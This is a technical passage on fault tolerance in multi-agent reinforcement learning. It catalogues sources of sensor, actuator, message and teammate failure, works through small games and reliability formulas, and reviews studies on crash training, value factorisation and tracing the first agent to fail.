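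Han and colleagues use a small game to show why this is difficult. Two agents each choose between two actions. In state 1 the team earns a point if the actions match, and in state 2 it earns a point if they differ. The game switches states when the actions match and stays in the same state when they differ. With accurate sensors and a discount of 0.99, a team that matches actions in state 1 and chooses different ones in state 2 earns a return of 100 from either starting state. The table gives the returns if the opponents can make either state look like the other.

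| Rule the team follows | Worst-case return from state 1 | Worst-case return from state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Match in state 1, differ in state 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always differ | 0 | 100 |
| Always match | about 50.25 | about 49.75 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 |

The obvious rule now earns nothing, because both agents always see the wrong state. Always choosing different actions is optimal from state 2 but earns nothing from state 1. To earn anything from state 1, the agents must sometimes match when they observe state 1. The opponents can then show them state 1 when they are in state 2, so that they sometimes match there too. So no policy is best from both states. Han and colleagues also prove that a robust Nash equilibrium, in which every agent's policy is a best response from every state, does not always exist.

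Equilibria are easier to guarantee when only the environment is uncertain, because an agent that sees the true state can choose its action for each state separately, while one with a disturbed sensor may have to use the same rule in two states that call for different actions. Besides the proof by Zhang and colleagues, *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) proves that an equilibrium exists, under an added assumption, when agents care about their long-run average reward.

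He and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists with sensor error, but only under certain conditions. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) also describes the result as conditional. According to Han and colleagues, the disturbance has to map the states one to one, so that no two true states look the same. Many real faults don't meet this condition. For example, a dead sensor gives the same reading everywhere.

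Han and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how often episodes start there and choosing the policy with the best worst-case average. They prove that such a policy exists if the states and actions are finite. In the small game, the last three rules all average 50 if both starting states are equally likely, but if nine episodes in ten start in state 2, the rule of always differing averages 90. Agents with a memory still need this weighting. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) proves that even policies that use the whole history may fail to be robust from every state, and it also uses a given distribution of starting states. A developer who lists sensor error should therefore also record where episodes usually begin.

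### Faulty actuators and corrupted messages

An agent can also choose the right action but fail to carry it out because a motor slips or a gripper sticks. *STORI* (2025), a study of randomness in test environments, writes this as a probability C(ã | a) that the intended action a becomes another action ã. In its example, the agent executes the intended action with probability 1 − α and a randomly drawn action otherwise. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating trained policies, likewise sets the strengths of sensor noise and execution error separately. Teammates may be unable to tell a slipping motor from a faulty policy because both produce the same movements. The distinction matters for repair because retraining the policy won't fix the motor.

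If agents exchange messages, a message is part of the receiver's observation. A corrupted one therefore counts as sensor error for the receiver, even if the sender and all the physical sensors work. (False messages can also affect the learning process itself, which is a separate problem.)

These boundaries depend partly on how the designer writes the model. Qu and colleagues define T over the agents' histories, so a change in what the agents observe counts as a change in T. Their StarCraft test adds noise to the observed positions of enemies, which most other authors would call sensor error. Every disturbance should appear on the list once, in a form that someone can simulate.

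### Timing, severity and scope

Two faults of the same average size can have very different effects. Suppose a drone's speed reading has a random error of about 0.1 metres per second, drawn independently each second. After 100 seconds, its estimated position is typically off by about 1 metre, because many of the errors cancel. If the error is always 0.1 metres per second in the same direction, the estimate is off by 10 metres. A worst-case error might appear only as the drone passes a neighbour.

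Random disturbances can model ordinary noise, and persistent ones can model breakdowns and badly calibrated sensors. Worst-case disturbances can model attacks and show how bad an unlucky fault could be. *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) varies severity by comparing random with worst-case fault policies, and varies persistence by comparing keeping the same faulty agent with resampling which agent is faulty.

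Random noise can cause most of the loss in reward that trained opponents cause. In the cooperative navigation game, Han and colleagues measured an average reward of −382 for MAPPO without disturbance, −524 with random noise and −572 with trained opponents. These opponents had trained against a different team, so opponents that trained against MAPPO might have lowered the reward further.

A reported "worst case" can also be milder than the true one. To test uncertainty in the environment, Li and colleagues draw 50 settings from the uncertainty set and report the worst result. If one setting in a hundred is disastrous, 50 independent draws will miss it about 60 per cent of the time.

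The list should also record scope, meaning whether a disturbance falls on one agent or on all of them. Li and colleagues use e = 0.2 when one agent is faulty and e = 0.1 when all are. In a team of five whose faults are independent, the smaller figure produces more faulty actions in total. At least one agent is faulty on 41 per cent of steps, compared with 20 per cent when only one agent is affected. But the single-agent fault always hits the same member, which may be the one the team can't do without. (Robustness to one source or scope is also poor evidence of robustness to another.)

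Faults in different agents are often not independent. If five agents are each faulty on 10 per cent of steps for unrelated reasons, all five are faulty together on one step in 100,000. If a shared radio failure causes all of those faults, all five are faulty together on one step in ten. The list of sources should therefore have a separate entry for each shared cause.

### One drifting drone, three causes

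Suppose three drones are inspecting a bridge in formation, and the middle one ends up two metres too far east.

The cause may be a west wind stronger than any in the simulator. The drone's sensors accurately show that it is off course, but its policy doesn't correct enough. This is a difference in T. The developer can include stronger winds in the uncertainty set and retrain, or ground the drones on windy days.

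The cause may instead be the western neighbour, which has received a software update and now flies too close. The middle drone moves off course to avoid a collision, as it learned to do. It is working properly, but its neighbour's policy has changed. The developer should undo the update or train the drones with more varied partners, since training them in stronger simulated winds would not help.

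If the middle drone's position sensor reads two metres too far west, the drone will settle two metres too far east while its reading shows it in the right place. To detect the error, it needs a second sensor or a way to compare positions with its neighbours. Training for stronger winds could make the problem worse, because the drone would learn to hold the wrong position more firmly.

All three incidents look the same from the ground. To tell them apart, an engineer needs the drone's recorded observations and an independent measurement of where all the drones were. If the recorded position is wrong, the sensor is at fault. Otherwise, the engineer can check whether the neighbour had left its usual path and whether the wind was outside the range used in training.

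### A list for another system

The table uses the same three drones as an example, with invented figures. Each entry needs a cause, a size, a pattern over time and a scope. A source of uncertainty may need several entries. The last column is for the reader's own system.

| Source | Place in the model | Example: drones inspecting a bridge | Your system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment: what actions lead to | T | Gusts up to 12 m/s; vary by the minute; all drones at once | |
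| Environment: what counts as success | R | Client now wants sharp photographs more than speed; permanent; whole team | |
| Teammate's behaviour | πⱼ, with e and π̂ⱼ | Battery fails and drone lands; lasts until the end of the flight; one drone | |
| Sensor | oᵢ, with limit d | Position off by up to 2 m near steel; persistent; any drone close to the bridge | |
| Actuator | between aᵢ and T | One rotor loses 15 per cent of its thrust; persistent; one drone | |
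| Messages | part of oᵢ | Neighbour's position arrives 3 seconds late; random; all drones | |
| Shared cause | several of the above | Faulty update changes every policy; persistent; all drones | |
| Usual starting states | start of the episode | Nine flights in ten begin from the east bank | |

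## Checking how far the task depends on each agent

A list of faults doesn't show which ones matter. If a battery fails and one of the three drones lands, the other two may or may not be able to finish inspecting the bridge. That depends on whether the task needs three drones and whether the other two have learned a plan that only works with three. Either can make the whole team fail, even if the landed drone doesn't get in the others' way.

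### Counting the agents a task can spare

Suppose each of ten agents works throughout an episode with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If the task needs all ten, the team succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If any k of the N agents are enough, the probability is

P = sum from i = k to N of C(N, i) × rⁱ × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where r is the reliability of one agent and C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i agents out of N. With ten agents, the team succeeds about 91 per cent of the time if nine are enough and 99 per cent if eight are. A single agent that could do the whole job alone would succeed 95 per cent of the time. So this team needs two spare members before it is more reliable than one agent working alone.

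Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, applied the formula to ten real robots that move as a group towards an infrared beacon. The robots follow hand-written rules and do not learn. A single robot on its own can't sense the direction of the beacon, and the group needs at least five working robots to make progress. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails, the chance that at least five still work after 100 minutes is above 99 per cent, compared with only about 12 per cent for all ten.

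However, the number of robots the group could spare depended on how they failed, so a developer needs a value of k for each kind of fault on the list. When two robots failed completely, the others always left them behind. When two robots lost their motors but kept signalling, they held the others back, and the whole group broke down in four runs out of ten. For this fault, Bjerknes and Winfield therefore assume that nine robots in ten must work. They also estimate that a larger group takes longer to break free, which gives more robots time to fail. They estimate that a group of 40 would succeed only about half the time, although their evidence comes only from groups of ten.

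The formula also treats the agents as interchangeable, which they often aren't. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a chase in which one of three agents relays messages between the other two. If the relay fails, the other two lose contact, but if one of the others fails, the relay and the remaining agent can still communicate. For such a team, we need to know which agents the task can spare, as well as how many.

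Small teams usually have the least spare capacity to cover for a failed agent. Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, trained StarCraft teams with deliberate malfunctions and compared them with ordinary QMIX teams. The training raised the return under malfunctions by 114.9 per cent with three marines and by 9.3 per cent with eight. They argue that a single failure does disproportionate harm in a small team. These gains are relative, so the comparison exaggerates the difference if the smaller team started from a low score.

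### A lifting game

A small game can show which effects of an agent's failure are unavoidable in the task and which come from what the agents have learned. Robot 1 can either start a lift or do a small job alone. Robot 2 always joins the lift if it is working and does nothing if it has failed.

| Robot 1's choice | Team reward if robot 2 works | Team reward if robot 2 has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Lift | 10 | −5 |
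| Small job | 3 | 3 |

Suppose robot 2 fails with probability p and robot 1 can't tell. Lifting is then worth

10(1 − p) − 5p = 10 − 15p

on average, which beats the small job only if p is below 7/15, or about 0.47. If robot 1 can see the failure before it chooses, it lifts with a healthy partner and otherwise does the small job, which is worth

10(1 − p) + 3p = 10 − 7p

| Probability that robot 2 fails | Always lift | Always do the small job | Look first, then choose |
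|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 3 | 9.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 6.5 |

When robot 2 fails and robot 1 lifts anyway, the team loses 15 points compared with a successful lift. Seven of those points are lost whatever robot 1 does, because it can't lift the load alone and the best it can do by itself is worth 3. The other eight are lost only because robot 1 sticks to a plan that needs a partner.

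In the top row, always lifting earns exactly as much as looking first, so robot 1 gains nothing by looking when it trains with a faultless partner. It also rarely experiences the loss from lifting alone.

Adding failures to training doesn't necessarily help. If robot 1 can't see the failure and p is 0.1, lifting is still its best choice, so it would learn the same policy. To make it switch to the small job, the developer would have to raise the failure rate in training above 7/15, and the robot would then give up 7 points in every episode with a healthy partner. Letting robot 1 see whether its partner works is better at any failure rate between 0 and 1.

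The same split works for a real team. Let J be the return of the healthy team and Jᵢ its return when agent i fails. Let Jᵢ* be the best return that the team could reach if agent i had failed and the others knew it. Then

J − Jᵢ = (J − Jᵢ*) + (Jᵢ* − Jᵢ)

The first bracket is the structural loss and the second is the loss from learned dependence. A developer can estimate Jᵢ* by training another team in which agent i has the fault from the start. This takes one extra training run for each agent with a distinct role. If the extra team learns badly, the estimate of Jᵢ* will be too low, and some of the loss from learned dependence will be counted as structural.

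If the structural loss is large, the developer needs a spare agent or an easier task. If most of the loss comes from learned dependence, the developer can recover it by changing the training or what the agents observe.

### Plans that assume healthy partners

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, built a task with almost no structural dependence between agents. Two agents on a 10 × 10 grid have 20 steps to touch two buttons. The team earns 5 when an agent touches a button and loses 1 on every other step. Each agent observes only its own position, so it can't see whether its partner is moving.

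A pair trained with QMIX did this task well as long as both agents worked. Zhao and colleagues then made one agent stand still for the whole episode. The other took the shortest path to the nearer button, touched it, and then wandered until time ran out. An agent that had encountered crashed partners in training also touched the second button. So one agent could complete the task alone, and the QMIX pair failed only because of what it had learned.

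Zhao and colleagues blame an excessive reliance on cooperation, which may arise from the rewards. In ordinary training the partner touches the second button, which ends the game, so an agent that has touched its own button earns about the same whether it walks to the other one or wanders. Training therefore doesn't favor either. Walking to the other button would have been the sturdier plan and, unlike the small job in the lifting game, would have sacrificed almost no reward. The agent also has a clue that something is wrong, because the game is still running.

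To train teams for such cases, Zhao and colleagues make each agent crash with probability α at the start of an episode and stay crashed until the end. A program that they call the coach adjusts this crash rate as training goes on:

new α = α + ρ × (I − α)

Here I is 1 if the team's performance has reached a chosen threshold and 0 if it hasn't, and ρ sets the size of the adjustment. With ρ = 0.01 and a crash rate of 5 per cent, reaching the threshold raises the rate to 5.95 per cent, while missing it lowers the rate only to 4.95 per cent. At a 5 per cent crash rate, the rises and falls balance when the team reaches the threshold in one check out of twenty. The coach therefore keeps raising the difficulty until the team fails most of its checks. It also discards draws in which far more agents crash than the current rate implies.

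They tested the method in StarCraft, where crashed agents acted at random. The table gives win rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Map | Agents | QMIX, 1% crash rate | QMIX, 10% crash rate | With coach, 1% crash rate | With coach, 10% crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 67.0 | 56.9 | 88.6 | 79.2 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s5z | 8 | 85.3 | 43.6 | 88.0 | 51.7 |
| 8m_vs_5z | 8 | 94.1 | 71.6 | 94.2 | 81.1 |
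| 8s_vs_3s5z | 8 | 88.6 | 68.6 | 93.9 | 71.3 |

The coached teams had the higher average in every comparison, but not always because they coped better with crashes. On the first map the coach added about 22 points at both crash rates. At the 1 per cent rate, a team of three has no crashed member in 97 per cent of battles, so nearly all of that gain must come from better play by healthy teams. The third map gives the clearest evidence of crash tolerance. The two methods were about level there at the lower crash rate, and the higher rate lowered the coached team's average by 13 points and the QMIX team's by more than 22. On the last map the coached team's average fell slightly more than the QMIX team's, and the coached team's results varied widely between runs. Teams trained with a constant 10 per cent crash rate finished between 1 and 4 points behind the coached teams in the 10 per cent test.

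Zhao and colleagues also suggest why training with crashes might improve ordinary play. On the last map, the QMIX team learned to keep attacking, which is an easy way to win when all eight Stalkers work, so training did little to push the team toward another strategy. The coached team learned to split up, so that some Stalkers drew the enemy's short-range fighters away while the rest concentrated their fire.

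In the chase that Shi and colleagues studied, a MADDPG team trained without faults completed 87.2 per cent of its tasks, but only 38.2 per cent when one agent failed at the fifth step. In a replay, the two survivors approached the target and then hovered in a corner until it escaped. Some of this loss may be due to the team's structure, because the failed agent relayed messages. In another replay, two survivors that had trained with faults did catch the target, but one replay isn't enough to tell how often they would.

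Training can also use up spare capacity that the task provides. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) simulated a machine with four parts, each with an agent that could inspect or repair it. In one version, the machine runs as long as any one part works. A near-optimal central plan maintained parts 1 and 2 and let the other two decay, because upkeep costs money. Agents trained with one learning method maintained part 2 alone, at a cost only about 7 per cent above that of the near-optimal plan.

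This machine is designed to keep running after any three parts fail. Under the cheap policy, it would probably stop if the agent for part 2 failed, because no agent has maintained the other parts. The costs include a large penalty for a breakdown, but the calculation assumes that the agents always work. Spare parts in a design are therefore weak evidence that the trained team can do without some of its agents.

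### What a factorised value gets wrong

Value factorisation makes it harder for a team to learn what to do about a failed member. Suppose robot 1 has learned to score lifting above the small job. QMIX's team value never falls when one agent's score rises, so it must be at least as high for lifting as for the small job whatever robot 2 does, even if robot 2 does nothing. When robot 2 does nothing, the true rewards are −5 for lifting and 3 for the small job. If training samples both equally often, QMIX's best fit is −1 for each, the average of the two rewards.

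Robot 1 can avoid this restriction if it observes the failure, because its scores depend on its observations. But it has to encounter such observations during training, which never happens if its partners never fail.

Bhustali and colleagues measured the effect in the Climb Game, where two agents each choose one of three actions. The rewards and estimates below come from their most successful QMIX run.

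| Agent 2's action | Agent 1's action | True reward | QMIX's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 11.10 |
| 2 | 1 | −30 | −9.54 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | −9.54 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | −9.54 |

QMIX's estimate for the best joint action is almost exact. But suppose agent 2 is stuck on action 2. The team's reward is 7 if agent 1 switches to the same action and −30 if it stays with action 1. QMIX gives all three of agent 1's possible actions the same value, so agent 1 can't use the estimates to decide whether to switch. That value is close to −9.4, the average of the five rewards for which QMIX gave this same estimate.

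*Weighted QMIX* (2020) proves that the pattern is general. If QMIX identifies the best joint action, it can represent that action's value exactly, but it may still misstate the values of other joint actions. More flexible mixing helps in some games. In a two-step game from *QMIX* (2018), the simpler method VDN earned a reward of 7, while QMIX earned the available 8. In that game, however, both agents were free to choose good actions.

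As Amato explains, when QMIX learns, it also assumes that every agent will take its best-scoring action at the next step. This causes another error. Suppose robot 2 is dead and robot 1 can wait a step before choosing. If robot 2's best-scoring action is still to lift, waiting appears to be worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, much more than the 3 points for the small job. The same is true at the next step, so robot 1 may wait for ever.

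Recorded crashes don't easily correct this error, because a crashed robot never lifts, so the training data never include what would happen if it did. A developer who trains with crashed agents should therefore exclude the actions those agents can no longer take from the calculation. Methods with a centralised critic avoid QMIX's restriction on how scores combine, but they also learn mostly from situations that occur in training. The team that Shi and colleagues tested used one of these methods, MADDPG.

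Factorisation can occasionally make a team more robust by accident. Bhustali and colleagues analyse a machine that has two broken parts but needs only one working part to run. If a breakdown costs 100 and each repair costs 10, the best plan is to repair one part. VDN has both agents repair their parts, because it adds up separate scores and can't represent that the second repair is unnecessary. The team pays 20 instead of 10, but the machine still runs if one agent fails to do its repair.

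This kind of error was expensive in the four-part machine. On average, the decentralised methods cost 0.3 per cent more than the near-optimal plan when the machine needed all four parts and 10.3 per cent more when it needed only one. VDN and QMIX cost at least 12.5 per cent more in the second case. Tasks with spare capacity can therefore be harder to learn well, although a breakdown does less damage in them.

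### When a team is sturdier than one agent

A team can also be far more reliable than any of its members. If any one of five drones can finish the job, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is about three in ten million.

de Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, studied a task of this kind. Simulated drones collect data from up to 36 sensors on the ground, and any drone that comes within 20 metres of a sensor collects its data automatically. The drones are interchangeable and only loosely coupled. If one drops out, the others have more sensors to visit, but the visits they were already making remain useful.

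A policy trained on teams of one to eight drones completed 99.6 per cent of missions when no drones failed. It did just as well when each drone had a 0.2 per cent chance of failing permanently at every step. This was a mild test, since the average mission took only 31 seconds and many teams may not have lost any drones.

A harsher test started with five drones and raised the failure rate step by step. At the highest setting, four drones dropped out after the first step, and the simulator kept the last one flying. The policy trained on varying team sizes still succeeded in most missions, but the policy trained only with five drones had a sharp drop in its success rate. Both faced the same task and failures, so the most likely explanation for the gap is that the second policy had learned to depend on its teammates. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could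 be chance.

The surviving drones also had an advantage because they could detect a failure immediately, much as robot 1 in the lifting game could look before choosing. The drones shared their positions over a reliable link, and a failed drone disappeared from the others' observations at once. A drone that stopped collecting data but kept reporting its position would be harder to work around, because the others might leave the nearby sensors to it.

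## Tracing how an error spreads from one agent to the others

A failed drone that keeps reporting its position misleads teammates whose own sensors, motors and policies all work. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) argues that coordination can break down even without a faulty component. If two aircraft disagree slightly about who covers which area, both may search one field and leave the next unsearched. The paper is a position paper without experiments and is mainly about deliberate interference, but the point also applies to accidents. To find where such a failure began, an engineer has to know how errors spread between agents, which can happen through the physical world, what teammates observe, messages, and network weights that several agents share.

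### The shared world and teammates' observations

When robot 1 lowers its end of the table, robot 2's end tilts too, however good robot 2's policy is. In *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2022) observed a similar effect in StarCraft. They trained three marines with QMIX to fight three enemy marines, then took control of one of the trained marines for part of the battle. In most of their tests, that marine ran away until its teammates had died and only then walked towards the enemy, much as the Stalker had done under Lin and colleagues' worst-case policies. Its two teammates had to fight three opponents, and a better policy could not have replaced the missing firepower.

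When undisturbed, the team won 95.5 per cent of its battles. When the marine departed from its policy on a randomly chosen quarter of its steps, the win rate fell to 32 per cent in one version of the test and 47.5 per cent in another. When it did so on every step, the team never won.

An agent can also disrupt its teammates without blocking them. In cooperative navigation, Liu and colleagues trained three agents with MADDPG to cover three landmarks. The agent they controlled sometimes left a landmark just before a teammate reached another. The teammate then stopped between the two empty landmarks and stayed there for the rest of the episode, even though its way was clear and covering either landmark would have helped the team. It had probably encountered few such late departures in training, so its network had no useful response to them.

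Liu and colleagues describe this as pushing the teammates' networks off distribution, which means giving them inputs unlike those they trained on. In the example, the other agent really had moved away, so every observation was accurate and checking the sensors would reveal no fault.

The scores suggest that much of the loss came from agents that nobody had tampered with. The healthy team covered 1.61 landmarks on average. If each of the three agents contributed equally, losing one would leave about 1.07. With one agent acting wrongly on every step, the team covered only about 0.5 in most tests, so roughly half of the loss came from the other two. Some of this may be physical, since a stray agent can bump into its teammates. When Liu and colleagues changed a quarter of the agent's actions at random, coverage fell to 1.31, but when they chose the changes for their effect on teammates' decisions,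 it fell to 1.01. Their evidence that unfamiliar inputs disrupted the teammates is indirect, because it consists of scores and replays rather than measurements inside the teammates' networks.

A teammate can also react too little. In another of their games, two agents stand on two landmarks so that an opponent can't tell which one is the target. When the controlled agent left the decoy landmark, its teammate stayed on the target as if nothing had happened and so gave the target away. (The opponent, which was also a trained agent, did not always use the clue.)

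### Messages and shared weights

A message can carry an error to a teammate far from the faulty agent, as when the speaker in Lowe and colleagues' game names the wrong landmark. This can happen without an attacker, since an agent that misses a message may keep acting on an old one. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) train agents that invent their own messages and test them over channels that lose messages and limit their size, as radio links between robots do.

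The average quality of a link is a poor guide to the harm it can do. *Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) examines teams where only the messages to one agent are false, and starts from the observation that some messages, agents and moments are much more sensitive than others. A drone can probably tolerate a wrong position for a distant teammate, but not for one about to cross its path.

It is often hard to tell whether a false message or a wrong action did the damage. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), experimenters ran games between language-model agents and corrupted both the choice an agent reported and the choice it carried out. When cooperation suffered, they could not separate the two causes. The paper identifies the test they did not run, which is to corrupt only the report. A developer can test any of these routes in the same way, by disturbing one and holding the others fixed.

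Agents that share weights can make the same mistake without an error spreading between them. To save training data, many developers train a single network and give every agent a copy. If that network misjudges glare on wet steel, every drone that meets the glare makes the same mistake, so a second drone can't correct the first.

During training, though, one agent's behaviour can affect all the others through shared weights. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied 900 agents on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn nothing, but an agent that defects against a cooperator earns more than 1, while the cooperator loses. All the agents use one network trained on their pooled experiences, so a random move by any of them can change the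 weights that all 900 use.

As the agents explored more, cooperation collapsed, and their shared network's internal representations of cooperating and defecting became harder to tell apart. Weng and Lee then divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. This consistently eased the collapse, so sharing one network across the whole population contributed to it. These agents earn individual payoffs and can gain at a neighbour's expense, so the size of the effect may be quite different in a team with a shared reward.

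### Flagging the first unstable agent

In a real failure, an error may spread by several of these routes at once, and the agent that behaves most strangely may not be the one that failed first. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding Patient-0, their name for the first agent to fail. They tested it on cooperative navigation with three and five agents and on a three-against-three SMAC battle, using teams trained with MADDPG and with HATRPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update can shift a policy. To simulate a failure, they replaced one agent's actions with the ones that looked worst.

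Stage 1 of the method examines each agent separately. Let a* be the action that agent i prefers at the moment. The agent's decision cost at observation o is

Jᵢ(o) = −log πᵢ(a* | o)

This is close to zero when the agent is almost certain to take a*, and it grows as that probability falls. Now change the observation by a small amount η and keep a* fixed. If the cost followed a straight line, its slope would predict the new value exactly. Stage 1 measures how far the prediction misses:

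Lᵢ(η) = Jᵢ(o + η) − [Jᵢ(o) + ∇Jᵢ(o) · η]

Here ∇Jᵢ(o) contains the slope of the cost with respect to each number in the observation. For a small η, the result is about ½ ηᵀ∇²Jᵢ(o)η, where ∇²Jᵢ contains the second derivatives, so the result measures how sharply the cost curves.

Suppose an agent takes its preferred action with probability 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.105, and the slope of the loss predicts a rise to 0.115 after a small change in the observation. If the probability falls to 0.89, the loss is 0.117 and the prediction is off by only 0.002. If the probability falls to 0.7, the loss is 0.357 and the prediction is off by 0.242. In the second case the agent is in a fragile state, where a slight difference in what it observes may change what it does.

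Shefin and colleagues first record this quantity in fault-free episodes to learn each agent's normal range. They then flag any agent whose value rises well above that range. The agent they flag earliest is the first suspect.

The calculation uses only the agent's own policy and observations, but a teammate's fault can still affect the result because the teammate's movements change what the agent observes. The calculation can therefore identify the wrong agent as faulty. In these tests, the faulty agent's policy was intact and only its actions were wrong, so its own signal could rise only after its movements had changed what it observed. By then, a teammate halfway between two landmarks might be reacting more strongly to the same movements.

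### Amplification and damping

Stage 2 looks for the source behind the first suspect. It uses agent i's centralised critic, Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ), to ask how the value for agent i would change if only agent j acted differently. Shefin and colleagues treat −Qᵢ as a cost and take its first and second derivatives with respect to agent j's action:

gᵢⱼ = ∂(−Qᵢ) / ∂aⱼ

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²(−Qᵢ) / ∂aⱼ²

If agent j's action changes by a small amount δ, agent i's cost changes by about

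gᵢⱼ · δ + ½ δᵀ Hᵢⱼ δ

The length of gᵢⱼ, written Gᵢⱼ, measures how strongly agent j's action affects agent i. Whether the effect speeds up or levels off depends on the sign of

Dᵢⱼ = gᵢⱼᵀ Hᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ

which is the curvature in the direction where agent i is most sensitive, scaled by the square of Gᵢⱼ.

Suppose an action is a single number, such as a speed, and the slope is 2. If the second derivative is +2, a harmful deviation of 0.5 raises agent i's cost by 1.25, and a deviation of 1 raises it by 3. Doubling the deviation more than doubles the harm, which is amplification, and Dᵢⱼ is +8. If the second derivative is −2, the same deviations raise the cost by 0.75 and 1. The harm levels off, which is damping, and Dᵢⱼ is −8.

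For example, if one drone drifts towards another, each further metre may add more to the risk of a collision than the last. But once the two have lost contact, drifting another metre apart hardly matters.

To trace a failure back from a flagged agent i, Stage 2 gives each teammate j a score:

I(j → i) = sum over recent steps t of w(t) × [1 if Dᵢⱼ(t) > 0, otherwise 0] × |Lⱼ(t) − normal value of Lⱼ|

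The weight w(t) is larger for more recent steps. A teammate scores highly if its own Stage 1 signal was unusual at moments when its effect on agent i was amplifying. The method moves to the teammate with the highest score and repeats the calculation. It stops when no remaining score is large enough to matter, or when it would return to an agent it has already visited.

Shefin and colleagues draw the result as a graph. Each failing agent is a node, labelled with how many steps it stayed unstable. An arrow from j to k means agent j affected agent k. Each arrow is labelled with the average strength of the influence, the percentage of steps on which the influence was both strong and amplifying, and the time between the two agents' alarms. To keep the graph readable, they drop arrows whose score is below a chosen fraction, such as half, of the highest score among arrows into the same agent.

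MADDPG already has the required kind of critic, which takes the agents' actions as input. HATRPO's critic estimates only the value of states, so Shefin and colleagues fitted an additional critic to recorded episodes and used it only for the analysis.

### A first alarm at the wrong agent

In one case, Shefin and colleagues used five agents that had learned cooperative navigation with MADDPG, and disturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The first alarm came at step 7, at agent 1. The signals of agents 0 and 2 had risen without crossing the threshold, and agent 3's signal had stayed fairly low. An engineer using only Stage 1 would have looked for the fault in agent 1 instead of agent 3.

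The critic's derivatives showed that agents 3, 2 and 0 were all strongly influencing agent 1 just before the alarm. Stage 2 followed the amplifying arrows back and correctly identified agent 3 as the source. Agent 1 had raised the first alarm because the effects of the disturbance converged on it.

The table shows every team's results in per cent. The correction rate covers only episodes like this one, in which a teammate of the faulty agent raised the first alarm.

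| Team | Algorithm | Source found by Stage 1 | Correction rate of Stage 2 | Source found by both stages together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7 | 66.9 | 98.6 |
| Navigation, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1 | 66.7 | 99.4 |
| Navigation, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1 | 40.1 | 92.8 |
| Navigation, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9 | 48.6 | 99.2 |
| SMAC | MADDPG | 84.0 | 70.8 | 88.2 |
| SMAC | HATRPO | 94.8 | 67.7 | 98.3 |

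Together, the two stages found the source in 88.2 to 99.4 per cent of cases, compared with 20 to 33 per cent for a blind guess. Most of this accuracy comes from Stage 1. Stage 2 matters mainly for MADDPG, whose signals are noisier. In the five-agent teams, Stage 2 missed more than half of the misleading alarms. Shefin and colleagues think influence in the larger navigation team is too diffuse to trace easily.

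The MADDPG result in SMAC is weaker than its high correction rate suggests. If Stage 2 had corrected 70.8 per cent of all the episodes that Stage 1 got wrong, the combined accuracy would be about 95 per cent rather than 88.2. Either many of those errors were of another kind, or Stage 2 also overturned some correct answers. Shefin and colleagues do not compare their method with any earlier one because, they say, earlier work on anomalies did not try to identify the first failed agent.

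### Critical and robust moments

If the derivatives measure influence, the same disturbance should do more harm at some moments than at others. To test this, Shefin and colleagues applied two equally strong disturbances to agent j for each ordered pair of agents in an episode. One came at a critical moment, when agent j's influence on agent i was strong and amplifying, and the other at a robust moment, when that influence was weak and not amplifying. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the disturbance at the critical moment led to the worse outcome. A method with no predictive value would score about 50.

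| Team | Algorithm | Longer instability | Greater loss of team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 3 agents | MADDPG | 77.7 | 48.4 |
| Navigation, 3 agents | HATRPO | 74.0 | 62.3 |
| Navigation, 5 agents | MADDPG | 71.3 | 51.2 |
| Navigation, 5 agents | HATRPO | 82.4 | 56.6 |
| SMAC | MADDPG | 54.5 | 47.7 |
| SMAC | HATRPO | 59.7 | 52.7 |

In navigation, the derivatives predicted fairly well which disturbance would keep the agents unstable for longer. In SMAC, their accuracy was close to chance. With 600 pairs in that test, guessing would usually score between 46 and 54 per cent. The MADDPG result of 54.5 is barely outside that range, and pairs from the same battle are not independent. One likely reason for the weak result is that SMAC's actions are discrete. An agent either shoots or retreats, so Shefin and colleagues had to replace the choice with a smooth approximation before they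 could take derivatives.

The last column matters more to anyone who has to approve a team. For MADDPG, the critical moments did not reduce the team's reward more than the robust ones did. Shefin and colleagues conclude that the derivatives capture weaknesses that reward does not reveal, but some of this instability may also do the team little harm. The evidence is much stronger that the method can find where a disturbance entered than that it can predict how much harm the disturbance will do.

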